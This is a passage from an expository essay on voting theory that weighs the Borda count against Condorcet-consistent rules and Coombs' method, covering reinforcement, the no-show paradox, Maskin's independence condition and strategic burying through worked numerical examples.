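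In a note to his published answer, *Which is better*, Saari (2006) points out that the Borda count can handle such voters, because a candidate's Borda total is the sum of their head-to-head votes. The irrational voter gives each candidate one point, which leaves a tie. He is right, but this weakens his complaint, because if head-to-head votes are enough to calculate the Borda totals, the Borda count cannot distinguish the two groups either.

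### Combining groups of voters

Another argument for the Borda count relies on a condition called reinforcement, rather than on the assumption that cyclic groups cancel. Reinforcement means that if two groups of voters would each elect A, the combined group must also elect A. If there are ties, any candidates who won or tied for first in both groups must be the combined group's only winners.

Peyton Young proved in 1975 that positional rules are essentially the only rules that satisfy reinforcement while treating all voters alike and all candidates alike. A year earlier, he had shown that the Borda count is the only one of these rules that meets two more conditions: a lone voter's favorite must win, and all candidates must tie if every head-to-head contest is a tie. Supporters of Condorcet-consistent rules can accept both conditions, so their disagreement with the Borda count's supporters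 is about reinforcement.

No Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing winners satisfies it, as an example with nine voters shows:

1. Two voters rank A > B > C, two B > C > A and two C > A > B. Whatever the rule, somebody must win or tie. Suppose A does.
2. In a second group, two voters rank A > C > B and one ranks C > A > B. A is the Condorcet winner there and wins alone.
3. Reinforcement now requires A to win when the groups are pooled. But C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 among the nine voters, so a Condorcet-consistent rule elects C.

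If the rule elects B or C from the first group, the same argument works with the letters changed. The Borda count elects A from the pooled ballots, with 11 points to C's 10 and B's 6.

Kemeny's rule, which Risse takes to be the best version of majority rule, partly avoids the problem. It chooses the ranking that agrees with the most of the voters' pairwise preferences. If two groups share a best ranking, that ranking is also best for the pooled group. In the example, the first group's best rankings are the three in the cycle, and the second group's is A > C > B. The groups have no best ranking in common, so this version of reinforcement does not apply.

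The failure also requires at least one district without a Condorcet winner, because if A beats every rival in both districts, A beats every rival in the combined electorate. Almost all the American ranked-ballot elections had a Condorcet winner, so the failure would rarely occur with two real districts.

Other conditions rule out the Borda count. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) keeps reinforcement and the equal treatment of voters and candidates, but adds a condition that limits the effect of clones. Only plurality satisfies all of these conditions, and few supporters of either Borda or Condorcet would want it.

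### Voters who do better by staying home

The Borda count also satisfies participation, which means that a voter never gets a worse result by casting a sincere ballot than by staying home. A ballot that ranks A above B gives A at least one more point than B, so it cannot turn a win for A into a win for B. (The same fact explains the count's low manipulation leverage.)

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation when there are at least four candidates and enough voters. Take an election with 15 voters:

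| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > D > B > C |
| 3 | A > D > C > B |
| 5 | D > B > C > A |
| 4 | B > C > A > D |

Minimax elects A, whose worst defeat is 9 to 6. If four more people vote C > A > B > D, A's defeat by C grows to 13 to 6, and minimax elects B, whose worst defeat is 11 to 8. The four newcomers prefer A to B, so they would have done better by not voting. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule also switch from A to B. Under the Borda count, the newcomers change the winner from D, their last choice, to A, their second.

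The same ballots prove the general theorem:

1. Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation. It cannot elect X if some Y beats X by at least two votes more than the margin of Y's own worst defeat. To see why, add voters who rank X first and Y second, one more than that margin. X must still win, since otherwise some of these voters would have done better by staying home. But Y now beats everyone, including X, so the rule has to elect Y.
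2. With 15 voters, D beats both B and C by seven votes, and D's worst defeat is by five. A beats D by five, and A's worst defeat is by three. The rule therefore cannot elect B, C or D, so it elects A.
3. With 19 voters, C beats A by seven, and C's worst defeat is by five. B beats C by five, and B's worst defeat is by three. The rule therefore elects B or D, and the newcomers like both less than A.

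Moulin's proof needs 25 voters, because the first step adds up to six more to the 19. Brandt, Geist and Peters reduced the number to 12 in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016). It cannot go lower, because their computer search found a Condorcet-consistent rule for four candidates that satisfies participation with up to 11 voters, though they could describe the rule only as a lookup table. With three candidates, minimax satisfies participation if it breaks ties suitably.

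Immunity to the no-show paradox is a real advantage of the Borda count, but it does little to offset the rule's vulnerability to strategic voting. Sincere newcomers who prefer A to B cannot replace a Condorcet winner A with a Condorcet winner B, because their votes only improve A's result against B. The paradox can therefore occur only when the election lacks a Condorcet winner before or after they join. A voter would also need detailed information to know when to stay home, whereas burying the main rival requires very little information.

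Unlike some other rules, the Borda count also never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, because such a candidate's Borda total is below average. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) cites Saari's result that the Borda count is the only positional rule that always ranks a Condorcet winner above a Condorcet loser. Minimax can elect a Condorcet loser, as it did when three allies each beat B by 60 to 40. Baldwin's, Nanson's, Black's and Schulze's rules and ranked pairs cannot, so this is a reason to avoid minimax rather than Condorcet-consistent rules in general.

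### Maskin's independence condition

A newer argument starts from Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. Arrow wanted society's ranking of A and B to depend only on how voters rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that, with three or more candidates, any method that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking must violate this condition, have a dictator, or sometimes override a unanimous preference.

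Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict. Under his weaker condition, the ranking of A and B may also depend on how many candidates each voter places between them. His example has 100 voters, 55 of whom always rank B > A > C:

| Ranking of the other 45 | A | B | C | Borda winner |
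|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > C > B | 145 | 110 | 45 | A |
| A > B > C | 145 | 155 | 0 | B |

Nobody has changed their mind about which of A and B is better, so Arrow's condition requires the same result both times. Maskin thinks the change in the result is reasonable, because placing C between A and B suggests a stronger preference.

He justifies this by imagining a spectator who knows nothing about the candidates. Suppose a voter values the three candidates at 10, 6 and 0, but the spectator does not know which value belongs to which candidate. If the voter ranks C between A and B, the values of A and B differ by 10. If the voter ranks C above both, they differ by 6, and if below both, by 4. The spectator can therefore expect a larger difference when C is between A and B, whatever the three values are.

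Maskin's theorem covers methods that produce a full ranking from every possible set of ballots in an infinitely large electorate. It adds several conditions that most familiar rules satisfy:

- The method treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.
- Moving up on ballots never hurts a candidate, and it breaks ties.
- Tiny changes in the electorate do not reverse a strict result.
- If several groups produce the same full ranking without ties, its top candidate also comes first when officials pool the groups' ballots.

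Only the Borda count satisfies all of these requirements and the weaker independence condition. The last of these requirements is much weaker than reinforcement, and Maskin notes that even Coombs' method and many Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy it. So the independence condition is what separates the Borda count from its main rivals.

Later papers have mostly extended the theorem. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024), Gendler showed that Maskin needs his pooling requirement when there are three candidates, because some methods very unlike the Borda count satisfy the independence condition and other sensible ones. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), Gendler showed that the requirement is unnecessary with four or more candidates. In a finite electorate, the only methods that then satisfy independence and equal treatment are the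 Borda count, its exact reverse and a method that declares everyone tied. In *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (2025), Barokas and Nitzan extended Maskin's result to finite electorates by requiring that small changes in preferences not affect the social ranking too much.

These theorems are impressive, but the independence condition is stronger than it appears. Suppose a third of the voters rank A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B. Equal treatment requires a tie. If the last group then moves C to the bottom and votes A > B > C, nobody has changed the order of A and B or the number of candidates between them. The condition therefore requires A and B to remain tied, even though two thirds of the voters now rank A first. A line in Maskin's own proof covers this case, and anyone who believes in majority rule has good reason to reject a condition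 that implies this result.

Burying is also a problem for the argument about strength of preference. In Maskin's example, the 45 voters can make A win by ranking C between A and B. If their true ranking is A > B > C, they would submit this same ballot to bury B, so the ballots Maskin takes as a sign of a strong preference may be strategic.

Maskin acknowledges that voters sometimes have a reason to misreport rankings, but says the problem is worse when they report numerical utilities. He also notes that readers who reject using strength of preference in political elections may still want to consider it in welfare economics, where no one casts a ballot. The argument is more convincing there. In earlier work with Dasgupta, he favored majority rule for elections with strategic voters.

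### Whether manipulation does harm

The idea that a candidate's place on a ballot measures strength of preference also helps defend the Borda count against the charge that parties can manipulate it by nominating extra candidates. Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, called the count "a rough means of weighting preferences". He thought it natural that new candidates could change the result, because more candidates make the measurement finer. He argued that calling this a fatal defect in effect assumes that majority preferences should decide the result.

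Dummett's defense works best for candidates who stand independently. It is much weaker when a party chooses candidates in order to win, as in Quiggin's 60–40 election, where B's party reversed the result by nominating a clone of B. Because voters always rank the clone next to B, its presence gives no new evidence of how strongly anyone prefers B to A. Maskin's spectator would wrongly treat it as evidence, because the inference assumes that any candidate is equally likely to have any of the values. Dummett proposed remedies for some of these problems.

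Aki Lehtinen defends false ballots more directly. In the simulations in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (2007), he compared sincere voters with voters who maximized their expected utility. The strategic voters elected the candidate with the highest total utility more often, even when their information was unreliable. Lehtinen thinks strategic voting lets people express how strongly they feel, which a sincere ranking does not, according to *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (Laiho 2026).

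The 45-40-15 election shows how this can work. Suppose A's supporters value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0. If B will win unless they bury B, and burying B elects either A or C, then burying is worth the risk when A's chance of winning is above 10 percent. If they value B at 0.9 instead, A's chance must be above 90 percent. So the voters with the most to gain are the most willing to bury.

This can raise total utility. In the next table, A's supporters have the first set of values, and C's supporters are assumed to value C at 1, B at 0.1 and A at 0. B's supporters always value B at 1 and C at 0.

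| How much B's supporters value A | Total utility if A wins | If B wins | If C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 46 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 46 | 15 |

In the first row, A's supporters have good reason to bury B, while B's supporters have little reason to retaliate. When A's supporters bury B, A wins instead of B and the total rises from 46 to 81. In the second row, both camps feel strongly, so both have reason to bury the other's candidate. If they all do, C wins and the total falls to 15. Strategic voting therefore helps when one side cares much more than the other, but it can be disastrous when both care a great deal, as rival parties often do.

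Green-Armytage and colleagues expect successful burying to lower total utility more often than raise it. They add that burying hides what voters really think, which makes the result less legitimate. Lehtinen's simulations give good reason to doubt that every false ballot does harm, but the simulated voters weigh the risks for themselves. The simulations are therefore less informative about a party that tells all its supporters to put the main rival last, whether or not those supporters feel strongly.

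Laiho reasonably argues that a measure of manipulability should influence electoral reform only if reformers explain what is wrong with strategic voting and show that the measure tracks that problem. One problem with burying under the Borda count is that it can let a minority defeat a candidate whom most voters prefer, as A's supporters do in the 45-40-15 election. The usual manipulability rates do not measure this directly, since they also count cases like the Queens recount, where false ballots would have given the majority its choice.

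### What Coombs' method shares

Few of these arguments support Coombs' method, which violates three criteria that the Borda count satisfies. The two-district example in the first section showed that it violates reinforcement, and the 45-voter elections showed that it violates participation and monotonicity.

Saari's cancellation argument does not support Coombs' method either. The method elects A in the 81-voter election, but if we remove the cyclic groups, it elects B by 28 to 20. Opposite rankings also do not cancel under the method, as an earlier example showed.

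Coombs' method also fails Maskin's independence condition. Suppose 45 voters rank A > B > C, 6 rank C > A > B and 49 rank C > B > A. Without the majority stop, A is eliminated first with 49 last places, so A finishes below B. If the 55 voters who ranked C first move C to last, C is eliminated first and A beats B by 51 to 49. The result between A and B has reversed, although no voter has changed their order or placed anyone between them.

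Coombs' method, like the Borda count, never elects a Condorcet loser. A candidate who reaches the final pair must still win a head-to-head contest, and one who wins earlier through the majority stop has a majority against every rival. Otherwise, the best defense of the method is still Grofman and Feld's theorem, which supports it on the ground that it elects the Condorcet winner.
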